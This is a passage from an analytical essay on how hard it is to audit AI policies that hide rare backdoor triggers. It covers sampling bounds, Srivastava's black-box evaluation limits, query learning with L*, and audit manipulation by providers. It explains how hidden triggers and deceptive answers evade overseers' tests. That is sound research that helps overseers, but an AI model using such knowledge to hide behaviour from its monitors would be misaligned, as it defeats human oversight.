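Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set the password class as an exercise, in a version with inputs of any length. In Gonen's solution, the learner names the password if the sample contains it and otherwise answers "safe" for every input. The second answer is wrong on at most one input. If that input has probability ε or less, the error is within the tolerance. Otherwise, the chance of missing it in m samples is at most e^(−εm). So ln(1/δ)/ε samples are enough, which is 300 for the tolerances above, whether the password has 20 bits or 200.

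When all 20-bit strings are equally likely, the learner can reach a low error rate without any examples. Answering "safe" every time is wrong on at most one string in 1,048,576, an error rate below one in a million. A random sample of 300 strings contains the password about once in 3,500 attempts. The rest of the time, the learner declares a system with a password to be safe everywhere and still meets the definition of PAC learning. An overseer can therefore learn a policy in the PAC sense without finding the one input that makes it unsafe.

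The definition weights each mistake by how often its input comes up, regardless of the harm it causes. An overseer could demand a smaller error tolerance, ε. Once ε falls below one in 1,048,576, "always safe" is no longer accurate enough if there is a password, and Gonen's formula gives a required sample size of 3.14 million. That is about three times the number of strings, so testing each string once would take fewer tests. Random sampling takes more because it repeats some strings and misses others.

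Valiant's original definition of learning would have rejected the hypothesis "always safe". Under that definition, the learner receives positive examples, which are inputs on which the unknown function is true, and its hypothesis must recognize nearly all of them. Valiant explained that if a function is true on only one input, a learner without positive examples would need an exponential search or a more powerful source of answers. If "true" stands for "unsafe", the positive examples are known failures, such as incident reports. One report that includes the password solves the problem completely, while a million random samples would miss the password about 39 percent of the time.

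*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once, and notes that standard machine learning typically can't rule one out without strong statistical assumptions. If a system answers a billion queries a day, an overseer who wants to make at most one wrong prediction a day, on average, needs an error rate of ε = 10⁻⁹. Gonen's method for the password class would need 3 billion samples to reach that rate. For the 8-billion-weight network, the finite-class bound rises to about 9 × 10¹⁹ samples, or about 240 million years of queries at a billion a day.

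A related problem arises when a system learns while in use. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) point out that most guarantees for such learners assume every mistake is recoverable and depend on trying all possible behaviors. They studied a learner that tries to avoid irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor for help. They proved that, in general, either the number of questions grows in proportion to the time in use or a catastrophe is nearly certain. Doing better requires further assumptions about the task.

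### Estimating one failure rate

An overseer deciding whether to release a system may need to know only the share of inputs on which it behaves unsafely, without having to predict its policy. To estimate that share, the overseer draws m inputs at random, runs the system on each and counts the failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^m.

The same expression appears in the proof of the finite-class bound, where it gives the chance that one bad policy survives. That proof multiplies it by |H| because any of the bad policies might survive. Here the overseer is checking only one policy, so the size of the class doesn't matter. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the overseer would see at least one failure in 300 samples with 95 percent probability. This holds for the password policy, a network with 8 billion weights and one a thousand times larger. It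 also holds for systems that choose their replies at random, provided the overseer samples one reply to each input.

Setting (1 − p)^m equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives m ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/m. By this "rule of three", an overseer who has seen no failures in m trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/m. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations. The paper credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and applies it to series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can exclude only death rates above about 3 percent.

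Srivastava calculates how many samples it takes to find a trigger that appears in one test input in a thousand. The average is 1,000, but an overseer who wants to be reasonably sure of finding one needs several times as many. The formula for that larger number is ln(1/η)/p, where p is the trigger's frequency and η is the chance of missing every failure. It also gives the other rows of this table.

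| Failure rate | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the password) | 3.14 million | 4.83 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatal crash to show that it is safe. Sampling becomes impractical for the rarest failures. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center warns that even billions of samples might not include one input that leads to catastrophe, and proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe from the network's internal structure instead.

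An upper limit on the failure rate is not evidence that the rate is zero. The password class is an exception, because a policy in it either fails on at least one in 1,048,576 strings or never fails. After 3.14 million safe responses to random strings, the overseer can therefore rule out a password with 95 percent confidence. Without the restriction to that class, the overseer could conclude from the same responses only that failures are rarer than about one in a million.

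The 95 percent describes the method, not the probability that this particular system is safe. An overseer who tests 20 systems, each with a failure rate of exactly 3/m, will on average see one pass without a failure. The rule also assumes that the overseer recognizes every failure. If the overseer misses half of them at random, the limit doubles to 6/m.

The policy must also be fixed before anyone draws the sample. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 prompts, finds five failures and retrains the model until all 3,000 responses are safe. The developer has selected a policy because it passes these prompts, so the rule of three no longer applies. The finite-class bound allows for such selection, but it requires trillions of samples for a large network, so it is much easier to draw 3,000 new prompts.

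If some failures do occur, the overseer may want to measure their rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a sufficient sample size of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) for an estimate within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ, again regardless of the policy class. An estimate within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes at most about 18,400 samples.

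### Srivastava's bound on passive testing

These sample sizes concern failures in the distribution that the overseer tests. Srivastava asks how well a passive evaluator, one who only draws random test inputs and observes the outputs, can estimate the risk in deployment. The theorem uses four symbols, two of which have other meanings in PAC learning:

- m is the number of test inputs, drawn independently from the evaluation distribution.
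- ε is an upper limit on the share of triggers in the evaluation distribution. In PAC learning, it is the error tolerance.
- δ is a lower limit on the share of triggers in deployment. In PAC learning, it is the chance of an unlucky sample.
- L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs, where loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

Deployment risk is a model's average loss in use. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs.

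1. On a single test input, the outputs can differ only if the input is a trigger, which has a probability of at most ε. The total variation distance between what the evaluator would see from the two models is therefore at most ε.
2. Imagine running both models on the same m inputs. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the inputs is a trigger and the two transcripts match. The total variation distance between transcripts is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m.
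3. In deployment, at least a share δ of inputs are triggers, and each adds L to the average loss or subtracts it. The risks of the two models therefore differ by at least δL.
4. Choose one of the models by a fair coin toss. However the evaluator uses the transcript, the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. Each time that happens, the estimate is off by at least δL/2.

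Multiplying the two quantities in the last step gives the bound. For at least one of the models, the evaluator's expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

When mε is at most 1/6, this is at least (5/24)δL. The factor 1/4 could be raised to 1/2, because whenever the transcripts match, the evaluator gives both models the same estimate, so the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2.

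Suppose a car always fails in snow and never fails otherwise, so that L = 1, and its owner meets snow on 90 percent of trips. The risk to be estimated is 0.9 for this car and 0 for a safe one. If snow occurs on one test drive in 100,000, the evaluator's expected error after 1,000 test drives is at least 0.22 for one car or the other. If snow occurs on 1 percent of test drives, the same bound falls to about 0.00001, because the tests almost certainly included snow.

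The evaluator may be unable to estimate the risk even when the bound is small. The theorem compares two fully specified models in a known deployment, so an evaluator who sees one failure in snow can identify which of two known risks is right. A real overseer who discovers that a car fails in snow must still find out how often its owner will drive in snow, which test drives don't show.

Srivastava constructs the models for the worst case and says the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The proof also requires the unsafe model to match the safe one exactly on all inputs other than the triggers. Slight differences on those other inputs might reveal the unsafe model.

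### What data from real use would change

If the overseer draws test inputs from the deployment distribution, triggers are equally common in testing and deployment, so δ equals ε and the bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − ε)^m. Very rare triggers add little to the risk, and common ones soon appear in the sample. The bound is largest, at about 0.09L/m, when triggers make up about one input in m. With 1,000 samples, it is at most about 0.0001L. The theorem implies a serious risk only when triggers are much more common in deployment than in testing.

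This bound therefore limits evaluation with the wrong inputs more than it limits black-box evaluation, despite the paper's title. An evaluator with 18,400 random samples from deployment can estimate the risk to within one percentage point without seeing any internals. Srivastava lets only white-box evaluators draw deployment samples, so part of the paper's difference between white-box and black-box evaluation comes from the data.

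Before release, an overseer has at best a proxy for deployment, such as traffic to an earlier model. Srivastava shows that if the total variation distance between the proxy and actual use is at most τ, the estimated risk shifts by at most τL. After m safe responses to proxy inputs, the upper limit on the failure rate in use is therefore about 3/m + τ. Williams and colleagues replayed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. With a random sample of that size and no failures, 3/m would be about two in a million. But if usage had shifted by τ = 0.05, the limit would still be about 5 percent, and more samples would hardly lower it. The overseer would do better to obtain more recent traffic or find out what had changed.

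Testing on real traffic also can't protect against a rare input that someone later learns to exploit. While nobody knows the password, it appears in the logs about as often as any other string. If it leaks, a malicious user can send it in every query. For that user's inputs δ is 1, and testing 1,000 random strings leaves an expected error of at least 0.25 in the estimated risk. The average risk over all users may stay low because one user accounts for a tiny share of queries, but a low average is not enough if a single use does serious damage.

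Random samples can still help an overseer recognize a trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a function so that its answer changes on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed with near certainty if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender repeatedly predicts the answer to the given input from small random samples of the function's behavior, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs. The password class has a low VC dimension, which helps with this defense even though it helps little in finding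 the password.

This defense depends on the attacker not knowing the trigger when choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that are true on exactly one string, a class of VC dimension 1. An attacker who knows the trigger can start with the function that is true only on the trigger and replace it with one that is true only on another random string. Whichever function the defender receives, it is true on one random string and comes with an unrelated input, so the defender can do no better than guess at random.

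## How many chosen questions an audit needs

An overseer who chooses the inputs can avoid the repeats that occur in random sampling and can follow up on a strange answer. Query complexity is the number of chosen questions needed to learn or decide something about an unknown function, and it varies widely between policy classes. In some classes, a few dozen questions are enough to identify one policy among thousands, but for the password policy, choosing the questions reduces the number needed by only a factor of about three compared with random sampling.

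### Two kinds of question

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines six kinds of question that a learner might ask a teacher who knows the answer. One of the two that matter most for audits is the membership query, which asks whether a given input belongs to the unknown set. The equivalent for an overseer is to give the AI an input and see what it does, which anyone with a chat window can do.

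In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis about the policy and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the policy differ. The learner cannot choose which counterexample it gets. In Angluin's example, the learner is learning which poker hands beat which. To make a membership query, the learner gives two hands and asks whether the first wins. To make an equivalence query, it proposes a rule, such as "the first hand wins if it has two or three cards of equal value", and the teacher replies with a pair of hands that the rule gets wrong.

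With equivalence queries, a learner who may propose any hypothesis can propose the majority vote of the policies that fit the answers so far. Each counterexample then rules out at least half of those policies, so a class of N policies takes at most about log₂ N queries. In the password class, the majority vote is "safe on every string". If there is a password, it is the only possible counterexample, so the overseer learns it from a single query.

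### L* on a four-state machine

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, moves to a new state after each symbol, and gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on the state it ends in. Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced L\*, an algorithm that identifies any finite automaton from membership and equivalence queries. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that L\* works.

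L* records answers in a table. Each row stands for a string the machine has read, and each column for a string to append as a test. Each cell shows how the machine responds to the row's string followed by the column's. If two rows have different entries, their strings must have led to different states. The table is closed when adding one symbol to any row's string always produces a row with the same entries as one already in the table. The learner can then build a hypothesis with one state for each distinct row.

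The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* run a later version of L* on a machine with two input symbols, a and b. Suppose the machine's response is unsafe exactly when the number of b's in the input leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner knows only the two symbols.

1. The learner tests the empty string, a and b, and gets three safe responses. It proposes a machine with one state that is always safe. The teacher replies with the counterexample bbb.
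2. The hypothesis treats b like the empty string, but appending bb gives an unsafe response after b and a safe one after nothing. The learner adds a row for b and a column for bb. The new hypothesis has two states, both safe, and the teacher replies with bbb again.
3. This hypothesis treats bb like the empty string, but appending b gives an unsafe response after bb and a safe one after nothing. The learner adds a row for bb and a column for b. The row for bbb now matches no other, so the learner adds it too.
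4. The table is closed, and the teacher accepts the resulting four-state machine.

| String so far | Nothing appended | b appended | bb appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | safe | safe | safe |
| b | safe | safe | unsafe |
| bb | safe | unsafe | safe |
| bbb | unsafe | safe | safe |

The row for bbbb matches the row for the empty string, so the learner infers that the count starts again after four. The whole run takes three equivalence queries, plus membership queries about 19 different strings, and the result predicts the machine's response to strings of any length.

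Learning a machine with s states and k input symbols takes at most s equivalence queries and s²(1 + k) + s log₂ n membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* recounts Angluin's proof that neither kind of query alone is enough to learn automata efficiently.

### A password in a 22-state machine

A finite automaton with 22 states can check a 20-bit password. Twenty-one of the states record how many bits have matched so far, from none to all 20, and the last is for any input with a wrong bit or more than 20 bits. By the formula above, L* identifies this machine with at most 22 equivalence queries and about 1,550 membership queries, if no counterexample is longer than 20 bits.

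Angluin showed that without counterexamples, every method needs at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 queries in the worst case. In the proof, the teacher has not yet chosen a password. The teacher answers "safe" to whatever string the learner tries and crosses that string off. Any remaining string could still be the password, so each query eliminates at most one candidate. Asking "Is the password this string?" doesn't reduce the number of queries needed if the only answers are yes and no. In the running example, the system may also have no password, so the overseer has to test all 1,048,576 strings to be certain.

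The counterexamples account for the difference between 1,550 questions and a million. L* first proposes "always safe", and the teacher returns the password as a counterexample. The teacher must already have found the password, so the equivalence query shifts the search to the teacher without shortening it.

An overseer limited to membership queries still does somewhat better than one limited to random samples. Testing strings in random order without repeats finds a 20-bit password with 95 percent probability after about 996,000 tests, compared with about 3.14 million random draws. Neither method is feasible for a 200-bit password.

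### What can replace the equivalence query

No teacher is available to answer equivalence queries about a real system. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which answers membership queries by testing the system and approximates equivalence queries with a systematic testing strategy. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019), which adapts L* to recurrent neural networks (networks that read their input step by step), calls answering equivalence queries the greatest challenge in using the algorithm.

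Angluin suggested that the learner draw random inputs, compare the system's responses with the hypothesis, and treat any disagreement as a counterexample. If it finds none in the whole sample, the learner accepts the hypothesis. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, the learner can draw (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) inputs for the i-th equivalence query. With the earlier tolerances of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 inputs.

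This turns exact identification into PAC learning, which has the same weakness. The random strings will almost always miss the password, and when they do, L* stops at its first hypothesis, "always safe".

The other substitute is a known limit on the number of states. Conformance testing checks whether a machine behaves as a specification requires, and here the specification is the learner's hypothesis. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found how to construct a finite, complete set of tests. Complete means that any machine that passes every test, and has no more states than the tester allowed for, matches the specification on all of the infinitely many possible inputs, as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains.

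*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes out the construction, known as the W-method. Suppose the real machine may have up to e more states than the hypothesis. Each test then has three parts:

- a string that leads to one of the hypothesis's states;
- any string of up to e + 1 symbols;
- a string that helps tell the hypothesis's states apart.

For a hypothesis with s states and k input symbols, the number of tests is at most proportional to s²k^(e+1), according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022). The exponential factor comes from the middle part. An extra state might be reachable through only one sequence of inputs, so the tester has to try every sequence. Ignoring the constant factor, the four-state machine above needs up to 64 tests if it might have one extra state, about 33,000 if it might have 10, and about 34 million if it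 might have 20.

For the password machine, the hypothesis "always safe" has one state, and the real machine has 21 more states. The W-method would then try every string of up to 22 bits. About 4.2 million strings are exactly 22 bits long, four times the number of possible passwords. Knowing the number of states makes the search finite but no shorter than trying every password.

The limit on the number of states must also be correct. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that testers usually have no sensible way to set a small limit, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If a chatbot's state is the text so far, 100 tokens allow about 10^470 states. The same paper shows that existing test suites are complete for many machines with far more states than the tester allowed for, if every state lies within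 a few inputs of one the tester already knows how to reach. The end of a 20-bit password is 20 inputs away from the start, so this guarantee covers it only if "a few" is as many as 20.

An auditor has to assume some limit on the machine being tested. Maler and Mens trace this line of research back to Edward F. Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in some other experiment.

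These methods also assume the tester can return the machine to its starting state before each test. Opening a new conversation does this for a chatbot without memory. It may be impossible for an agent, since nothing can undo an email the agent has sent to a stranger. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later showed how to learn an automaton without resets if every state can be reached from every other. Their method uses a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has ended up in. The password machine does not meet their condition. The first wrong bit leads to a state the machine never leaves, so an overseer who cannot reset it can try only one password.

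### Policies that differ on one hidden branch

The password machine has a million possible versions, but Shihab and colleagues show that a large number of candidates is not enough to make an audit hard. They study policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn rewards. Many policies can earn nearly the same reward and still act differently in rare situations, so an auditor cannot tell from a policy's score which one the developer has deployed.

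In the main construction, the system starts at a root and moves at random into one of M branches. Every action earns the same reward, so all policies are optimal. There are M candidate policies, and each takes an unusual action on one branch and the usual action everywhere else. The auditor can choose any situation and see the exact probability of every action there.

The theorem uses a number b that measures how informative the answers can be. For any situation the auditor asks about, all but at most b of the candidates give the same "background" answer. If the auditor has n queries and all M candidates are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one is at most

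(nb + 1)/M

Each query can single out at most b candidates, so n queries single out the true policy with probability at most nb/M. Otherwise, every answer was the background answer, and the auditor has to guess among the remaining candidates, which adds 1/M to the chance of success.

With b = 1, the auditor has to check nearly every branch to identify the policy with 90 percent probability.

| Branches (M) | Queries for a 90% chance of success |
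|---|---|
| 16 | 14 |
| 64 | 57 |
| 256 | 230 |
| 1,024 | 921 |

With one branch for each 20-bit string, the auditor would need 943,718 queries. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, M. The paper's title calls this "exponentially hard" and the growth is exponential in log₂ M, the number of bits needed to name one candidate.

Shihab and colleagues also describe a large class that is easy to audit. An agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving one cell at a time, and all shortest routes earn the same reward. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 such routes, more than three times the number of policies in the last row of the table. But the auditor can ask what the agent does in the first cell, follow the answer to the next cell, and ask again. On an N × N grid, this identifies the route in 2N − 2 queries, or 14 for the 8 × 8 grid. Half the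 routes begin by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half the candidates.

The audit is therefore hard because each answer reveals little. The password policy would be easy to audit if each response also showed how many of the leading bits were correct. There would still be a million possible passwords, but every wrong guess would reveal at least one more bit, so 20 queries would be enough. The theorem doesn't settle whether a real model's responses give such hints, which is an empirical question. Structure in the class can also help in other ways, as with the language models that Golowich and colleagues learn from queries.

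The audit gets harder if the auditor sees only sampled actions and not their probabilities. To find out whether the policy behaves unusually in one of M situations, the auditor needs a number of samples at least proportional to M/β, where β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one sample gives on average. For example, a policy might take some action 50 percent of the time normally, but 52 percent of the time in the unusual situation. With 64 situations, Shihab and colleagues put the scale of the lower bound at 160,000 samples, and a practical method that scans all the situations would take about 3.3 million. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

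Larger deviations are much easier to detect. Shihab and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, then altered their actions at one of 20 points. The lower bound on the samples needed to detect the change was on the order of 1,000 for a small shift in the action, but only 40 for a shift five times as large. If a policy is harmless almost everywhere and blatantly harmful in one situation, the auditor still has to find that situation, but can then usually detect the harm from a single observation.

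A developer can also shrink the class of policies before the audit by penalizing policies during training for departing from a trusted reference policy. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes, only 16 routes were still close to optimal under a mild penalty, and only the reference route was under a stronger one. The method helps only if the reference policy is trustworthy. Shihab and colleagues note that using it at scale would also require reliable ways to measure how far a policy has departed from the reference.

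### Srivastava's bound on adaptive testing

Srivastava proves a second bound for evaluators who choose each input in light of earlier answers. The proof selects the triggers pseudorandomly, in such a way that any new input has probability ε of being one, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The chance that m queries include a trigger is therefore at most mε. If they include none, the unsafe model has given exactly the same answers as a safe one. For at least one model in the class, the expected error in the estimated deployment risk is at least

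(εL/4)(1 − mε)

where L is again the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs.

The formula resembles the bound for passive testing, but it has ε in place of δ, the share of triggers in deployment. This makes the result much weaker. Because the triggers are chosen without regard to how people use the system, they make up a share ε of deployment inputs on average, and the hidden risk averages only εL. If one input in a million is a trigger and L = 1, the bound guarantees an expected error of about 0.0000002 after 100,000 queries. An evaluator who made no queries and assumed there were no triggers would be off by 0.000001 on average.

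For m queries, the bound is largest when ε = 1/(2m), where it equals L/(16m). After 1,000 queries, the bound is at most about 0.00006L. The theorem shows that an auditor cannot find triggers placed in this way by choosing questions cleverly, but not that the missed triggers add up to a serious risk.

Srivastava acknowledges that the construction cannot make triggers much more common in deployment than in testing, and says that such a gap requires privileged information. The paper gets this information from cryptography, but a leaked password would also work. The average of εL does not apply to a user with the password, because that user chooses inputs after learning the trigger.

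### Providers that change their model or their answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy stays the same during and after the audit, but a company under investigation may have reasons to change it. In 2022, Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang proposed a framework called manipulation-proof auditing. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to models that can fit almost any data.

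The provider first declares what class its model belongs to, such as decision trees of a certain depth. The auditor then asks questions and receives the model's true answers. After the audit, the provider may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to those questions, since the auditor could ask them again. The auditor wants to limit how much a given property could change after such a switch.

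The property in the paper is demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favorable decision. It can range from −1 to 1. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the class contains every possible function, the range of values still open after the audit has width

2 − (q₁ + q₀)

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has asked about. An auditor who has checked a tenth of each group is left with a range of 1.8 out of 2. The formula contains only the number of people checked in each group, not which people they were or how the model answered. No strategy for choosing questions can therefore do better than picking the same number at random.

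This result is another form of the counting argument for unseen inputs, because the provider may do anything on inputs that the auditor did not try. No strategy beats random sampling, but only because all strategies are equally poor. A random sample can still measure the current model if the provider keeps that model.

Godinot and colleagues extend the result to classes that can fit any answers on the audit set and still be accurate elsewhere. They conclude that nobody can audit today's large production models more efficiently than by random sampling. But for these classes they prove only a minimum width for the remaining range, so one set of questions could still narrow it more than another.

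The experiments cover four types of model on three tabular datasets, with 500 combinations of settings. Each audit covers a tenth of the dataset. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for manipulation. Tree-based models with enough capacity allowed almost the full range of manipulation on two of the three datasets. The settings that gave the most accurate predictions were usually easy to audit, which helps auditors of honest providers. But a provider that chose the settings most open to manipulation would in most cases have lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

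A provider could also give false answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a case Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators' searches therefore made the service as a whole look better than it was.

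A few false answers can change an audit's result. Suppose an auditor asks about 400 people, half from each group, and the gap in favorable decisions is one percentage point above the legal limit. The provider can pass by changing two answers. To catch such changes, the auditor can include some questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance from using the service as an ordinary customer. If it includes only a few, the provider will probably not have changed the answers to any of them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) showed that auditors can use prior knowledge about the correct answers to detect manipulation, as long as the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditors know.

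The 2026 paper proposes hiding the auditor's questions from the provider. The provider first commits to answers for a large pool of cases. The auditor then looks up a random part of the pool through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone fetch records from a database without showing its owner which ones. Because the provider can't tell which answers are checked, it would have to change answers throughout the pool to manipulate the audit.

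In simulated audits with 50 known answers, the method raised the chance of detecting manipulation from 68 to 90 percent for racial disparities in a dataset on criminal reoffending, and from 20 to 36 percent for gender disparities in credit data. In a dataset of hateful posts where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

The share of changed answers roughly doubled in every case, largely because of how the simulation was set up. In the ordinary audit, the provider hid half the disparity. With hidden questions, it removed the whole disparity from the pool to guard against an unlucky sample. A provider willing to fail about half the time could remove only half the disparity, and would not have to change a larger share of answers than in the ordinary audit. The paper's main theorem also gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass with high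 probability, but fewer might also be enough.

Hiding the questions protects the auditor only for cases in the pool. The provider knows those cases and can treat everyone else differently, so the pool has to resemble the people who use the service. The auditor can catch false responses with questions whose answers it already knows, but only if the provider cannot recognize those questions as checks.

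## When the data suffice but the computation does not

The sample sizes and question counts so far leave out the computation needed to find a policy that fits the answers. This computation is trivial for the password policy, since an overseer who has seen the password only has to write it down, but it is nearly all of the difficulty for other policies. Similarly, someone who knows the product of two large primes has enough information to work out the primes, but nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer.

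The same problem arises with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a yes-or-no value from two others. About 24,000 bits can describe any circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, so there are at most 2^24,000 such circuits. With the earlier tolerances of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula gives 1.7 million samples, which a service with a billion queries a day handles in two and a half minutes. Any circuit that agrees with all the samples is then good enough, but the formula gives no method for finding one, and there are far too many candidates to check one by one.

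Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Some classes can be learned from few examples, but not by any efficient method.

### Learning as codebreaking

Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that an efficient learner for certain simple classes of functions could be used to break well-known codes. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make any number of labeled examples by encrypting random bits and recording which bit went into each ciphertext. The rule that maps ciphertexts back to bits is decryption, so an eavesdropper with a learner that inferred this rule from the examples could read other people's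 messages without the private key.

A small circuit can perform decryption, so if the encryption is secure, no efficient method can learn every small circuit from random examples. Kearns and Valiant showed the same for Boolean formulas and finite automata, assuming that RSA is secure or that certain large numbers are hard to factor. Even predicting slightly better than chance would break the encryption. These results hold whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, so switching to a different kind of model would not help.

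The result for automata is consistent with the efficiency of L\*, because L\* can choose which inputs to test. L\* remains efficient when random tests replace its equivalence queries and the goal is PAC learning. An overseer who can choose an automaton's inputs can therefore learn it, but one who has only a log of its behavior on random inputs may fail even though the log contains enough information.

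Under the same assumptions about RSA and factoring, Angluin and Kharitonov proved in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that choosing the questions doesn't help with two richer classes, Boolean formulas and unions of many automata.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into an answer that looks random. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish its answers from coin tosses, even one that chooses every input.

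No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function's answer to a new input noticeably more than half the time, because an overseer who could do so could also distinguish the function from coin tosses. *Algorithms and Lower Bounds for de Morgan Formulas of Low-Communication Leaf Gates* (2020) notes that any class of circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions is therefore unlearnable in various models of learning. Learning remains hard even when the inputs are uniformly random, because the answers still look random.

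With a 128-bit key there are 2^128 possible policies. The finite-class formula gives an upper bound of about 9,200 on the samples needed, but 200 yes-or-no answers will almost certainly fit only one key. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would still need up to 11 trillion years to find it.

A policy that nobody can predict may still be safe. If a pseudorandom function only determines which of two harmless wordings a chatbot uses in each reply, an overseer who knows this can certify the chatbot as safe without being able to predict which wording it will use.

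### Noisy parity

A parity rule answers "yes" if a secret subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each correctly labeled example gives a linear equation about the subset, so a learner can find the subset by solving about as many equations as the input has bits. In the noisy version, each answer is wrong with some fixed probability.

Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits and 10 percent of the answers are wrong. In 5,000 random examples, the true subset matches about 90 percent of the answers, and the chance that any other subset matches even 85 percent is negligible, so the data are enough to identify the subset. But solving the equations works only if the roughly 1,000 equations the learner picks are all correct, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10^46.

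Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published an algorithm in 2003 that takes subexponential time (*Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth*, 2026). That is faster than trying every subset but not efficient. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that no efficient algorithm recovers the secret.

An overseer who can choose the inputs can solve noisy parity easily if errors on different inputs are independent. The overseer tests whether a bit belongs to the subset by asking about a random input, then about the same input with that bit flipped. If both answers are correct, they differ exactly when the bit belongs to the subset. With 10 percent noise, each pair gives the right result 82 percent of the time. Taking the majority result over 50 pairs for each of the 1,000 bits requires 100,000 questions and finds the whole subset with probability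 at least 96 percent.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

Each of these results depends on the assumption that some problem has no efficient solution. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) lists which assumptions support which results. Several of the results involve halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. AI systems put some of the assumptions in doubt in the fall of 2026.

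| Problem assumed to be hard | What is then hard to learn | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking RSA or factoring | Formulas, automata, small circuits | In doubt |
| Finding the shortest vector in a general lattice (a grid of points in many dimensions) | Intersections of many halfspaces | No efficient method known |
| Noisy parity | The best-fitting halfspace when none fits exactly | No efficient method known |
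| Solving certain logic puzzles in subexponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis) | Circuits without "not" gates | Refuted in October |

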